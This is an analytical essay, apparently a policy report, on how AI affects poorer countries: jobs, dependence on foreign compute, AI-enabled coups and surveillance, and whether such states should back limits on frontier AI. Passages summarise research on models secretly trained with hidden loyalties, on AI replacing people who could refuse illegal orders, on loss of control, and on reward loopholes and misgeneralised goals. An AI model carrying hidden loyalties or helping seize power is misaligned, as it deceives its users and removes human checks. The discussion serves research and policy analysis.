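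Research on outsourcing as a whole is inconclusive. Some studies that the World Bank reviewed find that AI increases the work sent abroad by making foreign workers more productive, others find a loss of online work, and others find no measurable effect. In the Bank's 2026 survey of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, few expected AI to reduce their workforce within three years. This is weak evidence about exporters, because most of these firms sell at home and those that export may not know what their foreign clients are planning.

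### What the optimistic forecasts assume

The World Bank concluded in August 2026 that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It reasons that these countries have too few doctors, teachers and advisers, and that training more takes generations. AI can help less-trained people do some of the same work. In a trial in Ghana described by the World Bank, a text-message mathematics tutor costing about $5 per student raised scores by roughly the equivalent of a year of learning. In Bangladesh, AI-assisted imaging increased the number of patients screened each day for a complication of diabetes by nearly 40%.

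The claim depends on countries having reliable electricity, internet access, skills and competent institutions. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and almost nine in ten of the region's ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text. Only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026. Even where people have access to AI, it doesn't always help them. In Kenya, an AI adviser for small businesses helped owners who were already doing well but made results worse for those who were struggling, because they tended to follow generic advice that didn't suit them.

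The Bank's growth figures are much more modest than its headline. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth in emerging and developing economies from 4.1% to 4.9% a year. Ten years at the faster rate would leave them about 8% richer than they would otherwise have been, which is a large gain but far less than a century of progress in income.

The same scenario raises growth in advanced economies from 1.2% to 3.6%. Poorer countries would still grow faster, but their growth advantage would shrink from 2.9 percentage points a year to 1.3, so they would catch up much more slowly. Everyone could gain from AI while the gap between rich and poor countries stayed wide for decades longer. The Bank attributes most of the difference in productivity gains to slower adoption in poorer countries, so policy could reduce that difference.

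The IMF sees missing the benefits of AI as a greater danger for sub-Saharan Africa than losing jobs. In *Unlocking the Potential*, Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026) combined estimates of job exposure and productivity with scenarios for how fast countries adopt AI. Three of the researchers summarise the result in IPS's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI—If It Moves Now* (2026). With today's preparation, AI would add 0.2% to the region's output over ten years. With better foundations, including reliable power, affordable broadband and digital skills, it could add about 4%. Goko notes that the region ranks lowest on the IMF's index of preparedness for AI.

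Four per cent over a decade is a useful but small gain, roughly what the region needs to keep up with a year and a half of population growth. It would come mainly from things African governments have wanted for decades, such as reliable electricity. The forecast is good evidence that AI will not soon put masses of Africans out of work. It is less informative about how Kenya or Morocco would fare as exporters, because estimates of this type start from the productivity of local firms and can easily miss a fall in the price foreigners pay for a country's services.

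### When a labour shock would be a catastrophe

Losing even a million jobs would be far less severe than national collapse. AI would have to destroy about three-fifths of the Philippine outsourcing industry, with nothing to replace it, to cause even the 5% loss of national output that Ireri and colleagues would count as severe. A loss of that size cannot by itself amount to collapse, because the Philippine economy shrank by 9.5% in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and had passed its earlier size by 2022.

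Indonesia is a more worrying precedent. Its output fell by about 13% in 1998, during the Asian financial crisis. Food prices soared, riots killed about a thousand people, and President Suharto resigned after 32 years in power. Still, the state did not collapse, and Indonesia became a democracy. The crisis suggests that a labour shock becomes dangerous when it is sudden, reaches far beyond one industry and hits a country where people already distrust the government. A decline in call centres over ten years would meet none of these conditions, but robots that displaced garment workers across Bangladesh within two or three years might meet all three.

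A slow loss could end up larger than a sudden one. If a country's growth fell from 4% to 3% a year for 25 years, it would finish about a fifth poorer than it would have been. Children would die of preventable diseases because clinics that the lost income would have paid for were never built. No single event would mark the harm, and no one could say with confidence how much of it AI had caused. People who reserve "catastrophic" for sudden disasters would not apply it here, although as many people could die.

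Frontier safety measures are poorly suited to preventing either kind of loss. Testing before release checks for abilities such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a network. A model that could replace call-centre workers by answering customers' questions politely and correctly would pass. Incident reporting wouldn't help either, because replacing staff with software doesn't count as an accident.

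Limits on developing more capable models could have some effect, mainly on jobs that are not yet exposed. Much routine office work can be done without a frontier model. According to the World Bank, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, and the price of its output fell from about $20 to a few cents. Many such models are open-weight, so companies would keep using them whatever governments decided about the next generation. The spread of AI into factories and farms, however, depends on advances that have not yet happened. Slower progress there would give countries more time to adjust, though it could also delay gains in health, schooling and farming.

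More time helps a government only if it acts, for example by extending social insurance to more workers, training call-centre staff for work that AI assists, or negotiating for a share of the tax on AI profits. Korinek and Stiglitz favour international reforms that share the benefits of AI with developing countries. A government worried mainly about jobs would have more reason to ask for such reforms than for stricter tests of frontier models.

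## Would a concentration of power leave poorer states worst off?

AI could concentrate power in three ways. It could shift power to the governments that host frontier developers, as António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has warned. It could give AI companies leverage over the governments that buy from them. And a president or general in any country could use AI to get past the courts, voters and soldiers who can stop him now. If power moves abroad, the poorest states would probably end up with the least influence, but some rich allies of the United States could lose more of the influence they have now. Poorer countries look more vulnerable to a seizure of power at home, because many have fewer other checks on a ruler.

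### Where the computing power is

A government that wants to run AI without a foreign supplier needs its own computers. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's exports of cloud computing, which customers rent over the internet.

| Income group | Share of world population (approximate) | Share of co-location capacity, June 2025 | Share of American cloud exports bought, 2023 |
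|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 77% | 84% |
| Upper-middle | 35% | 18% | 14% |
| Lower-middle | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Low | 9% | Less than 0.1% | About 0% |

These figures probably understate the American lead because they leave out the data centres that companies such as Google build for themselves. China and India make the middle-income groups look stronger than most of their members are. The other middle-income countries have roughly two-fifths of the world's people but only 1% of the capacity of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers.

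The United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in Epoch AI's estimate. Oxford researchers found 26 AI data centres there, 28 in the European Union and 22 in China, according to Futurism's *Artificial Inequality*, so the American sites are much larger on average. Only 32 countries have any such centre, and Africa and Latin America together have 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*.

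Model development is at least as uneven. Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people but produces less than 0.5% of all machine-learning and large language models, according to a newspaper figure that Iluobe and Selvan (2026) cite in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*.

A country can benefit from a technology without making it, as most countries do with airliners. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI, because they can adapt small, cheap tools. A country's lack of computing power becomes a danger when a supplier can use it against the country.

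### How a government becomes dependent

Suppose a tax ministry starts using an American company's model to find false returns. At first it can stop whenever it likes, but over the next few years it builds its software around the model, trains its staff to use it and hires fewer auditors. The model runs on the company's computers, so the ministry cannot examine it or confirm that the company has left it unchanged. If the model began to overlook certain firms, officials could find out only by checking returns by hand, and they would no longer have enough auditors to do so.

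The company can now charge more. The most it can charge without losing a well-informed customer is roughly:

*highest yearly price = rival's yearly price + cost of switching ÷ years of expected use*

If a rival offers an equally good service for $1 million a year, switching costs $3 million and the ministry expects to need the service for five years, the company can charge up to $1.6 million a year. Without a rival, the limit is whatever the ministry would pay to avoid going back to paper.

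A supplier can also cut off service, sometimes because of a dispute that doesn't involve the customer's government. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. Nayara's staff lost access to their email. The company sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A company in Malawi, a much smaller market for Microsoft than India, might have waited longer.

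Open-weight models reduce this danger, since a supplier can't take back a model that the ministry has already downloaded. But the World Bank points out that running one on a large scale requires either a foreign cloud company or a domestic data centre full of foreign chips. Nvidia, an American company, had 92% of the market for data-centre GPUs in 2023. A ban on chip exports would do its damage slowly, because a country's existing machines would keep working as they became outdated. Even when a data centre is domestic, if an American company runs it, American law may require the company to hand over data for a serious criminal investigation.

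Governments may also defer to a powerful supplier without being threatened. In 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of AI technology among friendly states. The World Bank lists 14 signatories besides the United States, of which only India and the Philippines are developing countries. Most of the signatories rely on the United States for defence and trade much more than it relies on them. This is consistent with dependence shaping their choices, though some may have joined for the investment. The World Bank compares this to the dispute over genetically modified crops, in which countries close to the European Union tended to ratify a treaty on the safety of such organisms early, while those close to the United States were slower or never supported it.

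None of this yet amounts to a lasting loss of self-government. That catastrophe would require much more capable AI, which could do most of the leading state's research, production and fighting. The state might then extend its lead every year. It would also need other countries' workers and soldiers less, and so have less reason to bargain with their governments.

### When the supplier is a company

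Many governments already have much less money than the companies they deal with. The largest American cloud companies plan to spend more on AI in a year than the annual GDP of many countries. The World Bank explains that such a company rarely needs to threaten to leave, because officials know how much switching providers would cost. Officials may also have to ask the companies how the technology works before they can regulate it. An investigation by journalists documented nearly 3,000 lobbying actions by technology companies in several economies between 2012 and 2025, with a rapid rise in Latin America. Some critics worry that safety rules would strengthen the leading companies.

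Governments weaken their position when they compete for data centres. India has promised foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047, and Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and cheap electricity. Each offer may make sense on its own, but if every country makes one, the companies get the benefit and may build in much the same places as before.

The host government gains bargaining power once a data centre is built, because the company can't move it. The government can then raise taxes or demand better terms, a shift economists call an "obsolescing bargain". Companies expect this, so they ask for higher returns or invest less where governments often change the rules. A poor country with a reputation for sudden changes may therefore get worse terms from the start.

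Building everything at home is rarely a practical solution. The World Bank warns that if each country built its own chips, data centres and models, they would lose the savings of a world market, and small countries would pay the most. It recommends that countries use several suppliers, choose open-weight models and negotiate as a group. India has a public alternative for payments. Its government-provided system handled about 70% of the country's digital payments by volume in the year to March 2024, and any private company can build services on it. That makes it much harder for one company to control how Indians pay, but few developing countries have as many engineers or users as India.

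Many African governments say little in public about these dangers. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and statements, along with the strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. They found frequent mention of disinformation, privacy and job losses, but very little about concentrated power or dependence. Kenya was a partial exception, since its strategy discusses the power of platforms and foreign control of data. Iluobe and Selvan suggest that officials know how to regulate a privacy violation but have few tools against a foreign company's dominance of a market.

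### Seizing power without people who can refuse

A president who wants to close parliament needs soldiers to surround it, officials to keep paying salaries and engineers to keep the networks running, and he fails if enough of them refuse. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops into the parliament building. Many of them held back, legislators voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. In Bangladesh in August 2024, the generals decided not to fire on protesters, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the next day.

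Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. They expect future systems to do the work of soldiers, officials and advisers, which could let a small group seize power without persuading many people to help. They consider this a danger even in established democracies.

The simplest way for a head of state to concentrate power would be to openly replace officers and civil servants with AI systems designed to obey him alone. Each replacement could look like an ordinary efficiency measure, but together they could leave too few people in important posts to block an illegal order.

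Power could also be concentrated in secret. Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve one person while appearing to obey every customer. If armies and ministries adopted the model, that person would have agents inside all of them. The model might also pass this loyalty on to its successors by helping to train them. A government that rents a foreign model would have almost no chance of detecting the hidden loyalty, and even the developer's specialists might miss it.

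A small group could also have sole use of the most capable systems for a time. The group would have the equivalent of thousands of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers, and could plan faster than others could respond. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to prohibit their models from helping with coups, check them for hidden loyalties and give several institutions access to the strongest capabilities. They also want governments to avoid putting one person in control of military AI.

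No current system could hold a capital city or run a police force, so the argument is about future AI. It also applies first to the countries that build frontier AI, where company leaders and heads of state would get the systems before anyone else. A coup in the United States could still harm poorer countries by giving one unaccountable group control of technology those countries rely on.

### Weak courts and imported surveillance

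Whether a seizure of power becomes likelier in poorer countries depends on how AI affects their other checks. Suppose that courts and legislators stop 90% of attempts in a rich country and 40% in a poor one, and that soldiers and officials stop 80% of the rest in both. If AI makes the soldiers and officials unnecessary, the chance of success changes as follows:

*rich country: 10% × 20% = 2%, rising to 10%*

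*poor country: 60% × 20% = 12%, rising to 60%*

The chance rises fivefold in both countries, but that is an increase of 48 percentage points in the poor one and 8 in the rich one. In Bangladesh, where the courts had done little to restrain Hasina, the army's refusal mattered a great deal.

The calculation assumes that courts would keep working without people to enforce their orders. If machines guarded the palace and were not bound by court orders, the courts would fail along with the army. An attempt to seize power would then almost certainly succeed in both countries, and the rich one would have lost more protection. So weak institutions make the harm more unequal if AI replaces some of the people who can refuse orders, but could matter much less if it replaces nearly all of them.

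Poor countries have historically faced a higher risk of coups. John Londregan and Keith Poole estimated in 1990 that coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the richest. Since 2020, soldiers have overthrown governments in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger, among others. These coups show that such governments are fragile, but they also mean that AI may add less to the danger where soldiers can already seize power fairly easily without it.

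A ruler in a poor country would also have to buy the technology abroad, which would give the supplier some influence over how it is used. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit had used them to store Palestinians' phone calls. A ruler who replaced his army with foreign AI would depend on the seller much as he had depended on his generals. The seller could stop him if it objected to repression, but it might help him stay in power if it wanted a friendly government.

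Surveillance is the part of this risk with the most evidence. AI makes it cheaper, because a government can use software to recognise faces in a crowd or search millions of messages instead of paying thousands of informers. The World Bank reports that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import these systems, especially after unrest, and that the systems suppress later unrest. Martin Beraja and colleagues found a similar import pattern in 2023 for surveillance AI from China, but not from the United States. The imports also coincided with a decline in the quality of institutions. They may not have caused it, since a government that is becoming more repressive would want these systems anyway.

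Uganda's police bought a camera network with facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei for $126 million. In November 2020 protests broke out over the arrest of Bobi Wine, an opposition presidential candidate, and the police later confirmed using the cameras to track down suspects. Dozens of people died in the unrest, most of them shot by security forces. The cameras did not cause those deaths, but they made protesting riskier because the police could track people down after they had gone home.

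Rich countries use AI surveillance too. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found it in at least 75 of 176 countries in 2019, including about half of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. The harm therefore depends less on who has the technology than on whether a judge or newspaper can expose its misuse. The World Bank reports that 98% of advanced economies and 73% of developing countries have data-protection laws, but developing countries rarely enforce theirs.

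Income is only a rough guide to these checks. Costa Rica had independent courts and regular changes of government long before it became a high-income country, while the Gulf monarchies are rich and place few limits on their rulers. The argument would be more accurate if it referred to countries with weak institutions, many of which are poor.

### Weapons and propaganda in poorer countries

Weapons that can attack without a soldier's decision already exist in an early form. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Libyan government in Tripoli had used drones to pursue retreating troops a year earlier. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, and said such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a human target by itself or killed anyone. The manufacturer says a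 person always makes the decision to attack.

The Libyan case supports the prediction by Abungu and colleagues that foreign states would supply AI weapons to wars in poorer countries. People in those countries can also be harmed by AI that their own side lacks. The Israeli military has reportedly used an AI platform called the Gospel to identify targets in Gaza. Most of today's wars are in developing countries, so their people are more exposed to such weapons, whoever uses them. Better weapons could also help a government defend its citizens against insurgents, so they could either raise or lower the number of deaths.

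Ghana's presidential election in December 2024 is an example of attempted mass manipulation. NewsGuard, an American company that tracks false information, found 171 accounts on the social network X that appeared to use ChatGPT to praise the ruling party's candidate, Mahamudu Bawumia, and attack his rival. Iluobe and Selvan note that OpenAI also documented attempts to use generative AI to influence the election. The accounts may have changed some votes, but they clearly didn't decide the result, since Bawumia lost by about 15 percentage points.

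Disinformation can do harm without changing who wins. During Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions in a country where more than 1,000 people had died in violence after the 2007 election. These cases don't show that voters are easier to deceive in poorer countries. In December 2024, Romania, a high-income country, annulled the first round of its presidential election after its intelligence services reported a covert online campaign.

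### Who would lose most, and who could bargain

France would lose a great deal of influence in a world run from Washington and Beijing, because it now has nuclear weapons, a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and a leading AI company, Mistral. Malawi has little influence to lose, so its position would change less, but it would still end up worse off than France.

Rich countries are also more exposed to an immediate cut-off of American cloud services. They buy 84% of America's cloud exports, and the World Bank notes that even Europe's largest economies have few big cloud providers of their own. If American companies stopped serving foreign customers, offices and hospitals in Germany would suffer more than those in Malawi, where the disruption would affect far fewer people.

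Wealth does not guarantee good treatment either. In January 2025 the United States announced a rule that exempted 18 close partners from limits on buying advanced AI chips. It set caps for Switzerland, Israel and Poland, as well as for Kenya and India. A new administration withdrew the rule in May before its main requirements took effect.

Rich countries, however, have more ways to respond to pressure. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips use. Germany can act through the European Union, a market of 450 million people that American companies would not want to lose. These countries are less vulnerable than their dependence on American cloud companies suggests.

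Some developing countries have comparable leverage, China most of all. It restricted exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, and suspended several of the latest measures until November 2026 after the United States made concessions. The restrictions worked because China both mines and refines these metals. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, and the price more than doubled in 2025 after the country restricted exports. But Chinese companies refine most of that cobalt, and it goes mainly into batteries. The World Bank concludes that minerals rarely give a country much bargaining power unless it can also process them.

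Energy could help a few others. Brazil is trying to attract data centres with its hydroelectric and solar power, according to Computer Weekly. The best-known deal of this type is with a rich country, the United Arab Emirates, which plans a five-gigawatt AI campus with the United States. Data are harder to bargain with than minerals, because in many developing countries they are scattered among agencies, informal businesses and small language communities. A large market is more useful. India can offer AI companies more than a billion potential customers, and companies would lose a lot by offending its government.

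Small states can offer neither minerals nor a large market, but each has the same vote as the United States in the UN General Assembly. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, has been able to demand a "kill switch" for AI before a world audience despite her country's size. The Assembly can give such a demand attention and legitimacy, but it cannot make a government or company carry it out.

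## Does greater exposure give a poorer country reason to back limits on frontier AI?

A country that would suffer more than others from an AI catastrophe has more to gain from preventing it, but the measures that would prevent it may also hurt that country more. If AI would bring a poor country better clinics and schools, a year's delay could do more harm there than in a rich country. A government also has to consider how much difference its support would make, which is very little for Malawi but could be a good deal for India.

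### When a limit is worth its cost

Suppose governments are considering a rule that would delay more capable AI by *d* years, and that each year of delay costs a country *B* in lost benefits. The rule removes a share *r* of the risk of a catastrophe in which the country would lose *L*. If the catastrophe has probability *p* without the rule, the rule saves the country *prL* on average and costs it *dB*. It is worth the cost when:

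*p > dB ÷ (rL)*

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Two invented countries illustrate the calculation, with *B* and *L* as percentages of one year's national income. A year's delay costs the rich country 1% and the poor country 3%. The catastrophe would cost the rich country 100% and the poor country 200%. In both countries, the rule causes one year of delay and halves the risk of catastrophe.

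*rich country: (1 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 2%*

*poor country: (1 × 3) ÷ (0.5 × 200) = 3%*

The catastrophe would hurt the poor country twice as badly as the rich one, but the poor country gives up three times as much under the rule. The catastrophe therefore has to be more likely before the rule makes sense for the poor country.

A loss of two years' income is less far-fetched than it sounds, because it can include the value of lives lost. Some guidelines for cost-benefit analysis value preventing one death at about 100 times yearly income per person, so a pandemic that killed 2% of the population would be equivalent to losing two years' income. Delay can also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. The poor country's 3% a year is equivalent to three such deaths per 10,000 people each year, or roughly one in 25 of all deaths in a typical low-income country. Preventing that many deaths would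 be a very large effect for one technology, so 3% is a generous estimate of the benefits.

The two countries disagree only if the probability of an AI catastrophe is between 2% and 3%. At 10% both should want the rule, and at 1% neither should. Nobody can estimate the probability that precisely, so larger changes in the other figures matter more.

| Poor country's figures | Break-even probability |
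|---|---|
| As above (*d* = 1, *B* = 3, *r* = 0.5, *L* = 200) | 3% |
| Catastrophe costs four years' income (*L* = 400) | 1.5% |
| Delay costs 1% of income a year (*B* = 1) | 1% |
| Delay lasts about five weeks (*d* = 0.1) | 0.3% |
| Rule removes only a tenth of the risk (*r* = 0.1) | 15% |

Either of the changes to *L* and *B* reverses the ranking and gives the poor country more reason than the rich one to want the rule. In general, if the rule works equally well in both countries, the poor country has the lower break-even point only when its catastrophe loss, relative to the rich country's, is greater than its relative loss from delay. Here, its catastrophe loss would have to be more than three times the rich country's. A shorter delay helps both countries equally and does not change the ranking.

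The length of the delay depends on the measure. Testing a model before release may take weeks, and incident reporting need not delay anything, while a pause could last years. The development-first objection is therefore much stronger against a pause than against testing.

Poor countries also differ in how much benefit they would lose. The IMF's ten-year forecasts for sub-Saharan Africa range from a gain of 0.2% of output to about 4%, depending on how well prepared countries are to use AI. Using those figures as a proxy for *B* gives a break-even probability of 0.2% to about 4%. The countries least prepared to use AI have the least to lose from a delay, and they often have the weakest hospitals and computer defences. The argument from exposure is therefore stronger for Malawi than for India or Viet Nam, which could gain a lot from AI soon.

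Much of what poorer countries want from AI, such as tutoring by text message, works without the next frontier model. But cheap models tend to follow frontier ones by a few months or years, so slower progress at the frontier would eventually delay cheap models too.

Governments also disagree about how heavily to weigh a future disaster against present poverty. If a government discounts losses by 5% a year and expects the catastrophe in ten years, the poor country's break-even probability rises from 3% to about 5%. A finance minister who cannot pay nurses this year may use a higher discount rate.

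The poor country has a reason to want a say in the rule, whichever country has the lower break-even point. If the United States sets the rule to suit itself, the rule may be more or less cautious than the poor country would choose.

### If AI systems escaped human control

If AI systems escaped control and killed everyone, every country would lose equally, so the case for frontier safety would rest on a shared risk. Valuing each life at 100 years' income makes the loss 10,000% of a year's income in every country. The break-even probability is then 0.02% for the rich country and 0.06% for the poor one. The poor country's figure is still higher because it loses more from delay, but anyone who takes this danger seriously would put its probability well above both figures.

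Critics of this reasoning point out that an enormous loss multiplied by a tiny, unmeasurable probability can justify almost any rule. One could just as easily imagine a delay leaving the world without the AI it needed to stop a natural pandemic. The calculation is persuasive only if there is some evidence that loss of control could happen. AI agents provided some when they broke into real systems during tests in 2026, though those incidents were nowhere near a threat to humanity.

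A partial loss of control could still harm some countries more than others. In February 2026, Ireri and colleagues considered whether Africa might face its own forms of misalignment, in which a model fails to do what people intend. They looked separately at how a model learns, how it is built and what data it learns from.

The mathematics of training is the same everywhere, so a model will exploit a loophole in its reward in any country where people use the model. Developers in Africa also use the same basic model designs as developers elsewhere, and a model with one of these designs can learn the wrong goal when that goal coincides with the right one during training. Suppose a model learns to rank patients from the records of a hospital where the sickest people always have the longest files. It may learn to put patients with long files first. In a rural clinic with short paper records, it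 could then put the sickest patients last.

The data do differ, because African languages, values and living conditions are often missing from a model's training data. But Ireri and colleagues reason that all such data come from the same human population, with the same basic needs and abilities, so unfamiliar conditions can reveal a hidden fault, as in the rural clinic, but don't create a new kind of fault. The same applies when a developer adjusts a model with local data. They conclude that Africa is more likely to expose universal failures than to produce distinct ones.

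The support for this is theoretical rather than experimental, and the point about data almost guarantees the conclusion, because if every dataset is a sample of the same humanity, no region could have a failure mode of its own. A government will care more about how often a fault occurs than whether it is unique to its region. If a medical model misread symptoms ten times as often in Hausa as in English, Nigeria would have a serious problem even if the same kind of fault occurred everywhere.

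The conclusion weakens the claim that poorer countries face a special danger from loss of control, but it gives rich countries a reason to pay for tests in African conditions, since criminals anywhere can exploit a safeguard that fails in an African language. Ireri and colleagues estimate that the computers needed to run a large open-weight model for such tests cost $40,000 to $300,000 second-hand, while a machine for a mid-sized model costs $4,500 to $9,000. They recommend using small models for most of the work and expensive ones only for the hardest cases. They also want AI companies to test under conditions typical of poorer countries, and African governments to write detailed testing requirements into law. A country could support these measures without giving up much growth.

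### What existing limits cost poorer countries

Chip export controls show that a restriction can burden poorer countries without protecting them much. The United States never enforced its January 2025 chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the repeal also removed an export control on the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

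A narrower rule replaced it on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It mainly targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, explains that suppliers now need a licence if a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in a restricted country. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A start-up in Kinshasa is unlikely to rent that much, so this part of the rule will have little direct effect on most poor countries.

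Buying chips directly is harder. The United States normally refuses to sell advanced chips to Macau and to places under an American arms embargo, which include Afghanistan, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen as well as China and Russia. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case decisions on some chips for China and Macau. Katten describes no similar exception for the other restricted countries. A university in South Sudan may therefore have less chance of buying one of these chips than a company in Shanghai, although only the company could plausibly build a frontier model.

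The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. All but Singapore are developing countries. Exports to about 40 countries already needed such licences, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and officials can add more. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in the five new countries if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta more easily than an Indonesian competitor. These terms could still change, because the government is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

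These controls are only loosely related to frontier safety. They may make it harder for a hostile group to train a dangerous model, but they don't require anyone to test one or limit what American companies can build. Suppose they cost a poor country 0.5% of its income over a year and remove 2% of its risk. If a catastrophe would cost it 200% of a year's income, the break-even probability is 12.5%, about four times the figure for the general rule. A government could reasonably support testing and oppose controls like these.

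Safety rules can also favour the leading companies. A set of tests that costs $5 million would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $50 billion a year, but half at a company with $10 million. Poorer countries could then have fewer suppliers and pay higher prices. A rule that applied only to frontier models would do less damage, because almost no company in a developing country outside China builds one. Limits on who may use a finished model, such as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, hurt poorer countries more directly.

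Open-weight models make it harder for a poorer country to decide whether to back limits. They protect a ministry from losing access, and researchers there can examine them and adapt them to local languages. But attackers can also strip out the models' safeguards.

Limited computing power and unreliable electricity reduce the benefits of open models in Africa. In a study cited by Brookings, only 1% of data scientists using Zindi, an African platform, had their own GPUs at work, and another 4% paid to use them through the cloud. The rest relied on ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight limits. Sub-Saharan African countries average 87 power cuts a year, compared with one in North America.

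Whether a limit should exempt open-weight models depends on how much benefit the exemption preserves and how much protection it removes. Suppose the exemption cuts the poor country's yearly loss from delay from 3 to 1, because people keep the models they use most, but the rule removes only a quarter of the risk instead of half. The break-even probability falls from 3% to 2%, so the exemption makes the rule easier to justify. If the exemption cut the yearly loss only to 2, the break-even probability would rise to 4%.

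### Resilience, growth, access and leaving the cost to others

A government could instead try to reduce the damage from a catastrophe rather than its probability. If the poor country spends 1% of a year's income on clinics and backup systems, and these reduce its catastrophe loss by a fifth, the break-even probability is 1 ÷ (0.2 × 200), or 2.5%, slightly lower than the rule's 3%. Clinics also treat people in natural epidemics, and backup systems help after floods, so the spending may be worth it even if an AI catastrophe never happens.

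The plan's weakness is that the state may not be able to carry it out. Ireri and colleagues recommend that risk analysts allow for the chance that a government with little capacity will not respond effectively. If the money produces only half the planned protection, the break-even probability doubles to 5%. Resilience can replace frontier safety only for disasters that people could survive, since clinics would not help if AI systems killed everyone. For survivable disasters, resilience also makes a limit less valuable. If it reduces the poor country's loss from 200 to 160, the rule's break-even probability rises from 3% to 3.75%.

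Growth also builds resilience, but slowly. The estimate by Middelanis and colleagues implies that a country left permanently 3% poorer by a delay would lose only about 0.3 percentage points of resilience, a small effect compared with halving the risk. Decades of growth would protect a country much more, but frontier AI may become dangerous before then. The better reason to value growth is that people live longer and more comfortably in the meantime, which the formula already counts in *B*.

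Wider access to AI could bring these benefits sooner and give defenders better tools, but it does not make frontier models safer. Developers alone now decide what to share. Sienka Dounia, an African AI safety researcher, told Brookings that companies are sceptical when he asks for access to models. Brookings recommends that African researchers offer something companies need in return, such as tests in languages the companies cannot check themselves.

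Rich countries could also offer poorer ones access to AI in return for backing limits. If a guarantee of cheap access to tested models halved the poor country's loss from delay, its break-even probability would fall to 1.5%, below the rich country's. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a precedent. It gave developing countries ten more years to comply, and in 1990 governments agreed on a fund to help with their costs.

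A government may also want limits but leave others to secure them. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 5%. The rule then saves the poor country 5% of a year's income on average and costs it 3%, a net gain of 2%. If the country's lobbying raises the chance of the rule by one percentage point, the lobbying is worth 0.02% of a year's income, or $4 million for an economy of $20 billion. That would justify paying a few diplomats, but not a trade dispute with the United States. If every small country reasons this way, none will push for the rule. A coalition of 40 could have much more influence and would spread the cost.

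### What leverage poorer countries have

The value of lobbying depends on whether a country can influence how others build AI. Abungu and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper on "apparent bystanders" that some countries in the Global South could have more influence than researchers assumed. Their main examples were India and Singapore, but Singapore is one of the world's richest countries, so its example is weak evidence about poorer ones.

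Abungu and colleagues identify four kinds of leverage, including one that comes from hosting the computers that train advanced AI. India had built 18 public supercomputers by 2023, and Amazon and Microsoft were planning data centres of more than a gigawatt there. A host government could require companies to report large training runs, check who their customers are, and pause training if a model shows dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that American companies have preferred to train near home, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in Iowa, but argue that companies could train in India because training doesn't need quick communication with users.

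This leverage depends on a company needing that particular country. If India imposed strict rules, a company could train in Texas instead. Abungu and colleagues also relied on an estimate that a data centre needs at least ten megawatts to host an AI supercomputer, a threshold many countries could have met. The campus planned for the United Arab Emirates is five gigawatts, 500 times that threshold. The November 2026 chip rule shows that the country controlling the chips can dictate terms to the host. Under the rule, American suppliers must find out who a foreign data centre's customers are, and if the operator refuses to say, the United States presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

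Workers in poorer countries also help train AI by rating and labelling its answers. In Kenya, an outsourcing company called Sama paid about $13 to $16 a day for this work. Abungu and colleagues propose higher minimum wages, psychological support and higher taxes on the industry, partly to make advanced AI more expensive to build. The workers may well deserve better pay, but raising companies' costs in this way is a poor way to pursue safety. Companies could afford the increase, move the work elsewhere or use AI to rate the answers. Human ratings also help teach models to refuse harmful requests, so a company that used fewer of them might release a less safe model. Abungu and colleagues accept that companies may just pay more, and they assume that no company would want to release a badly misaligned model.

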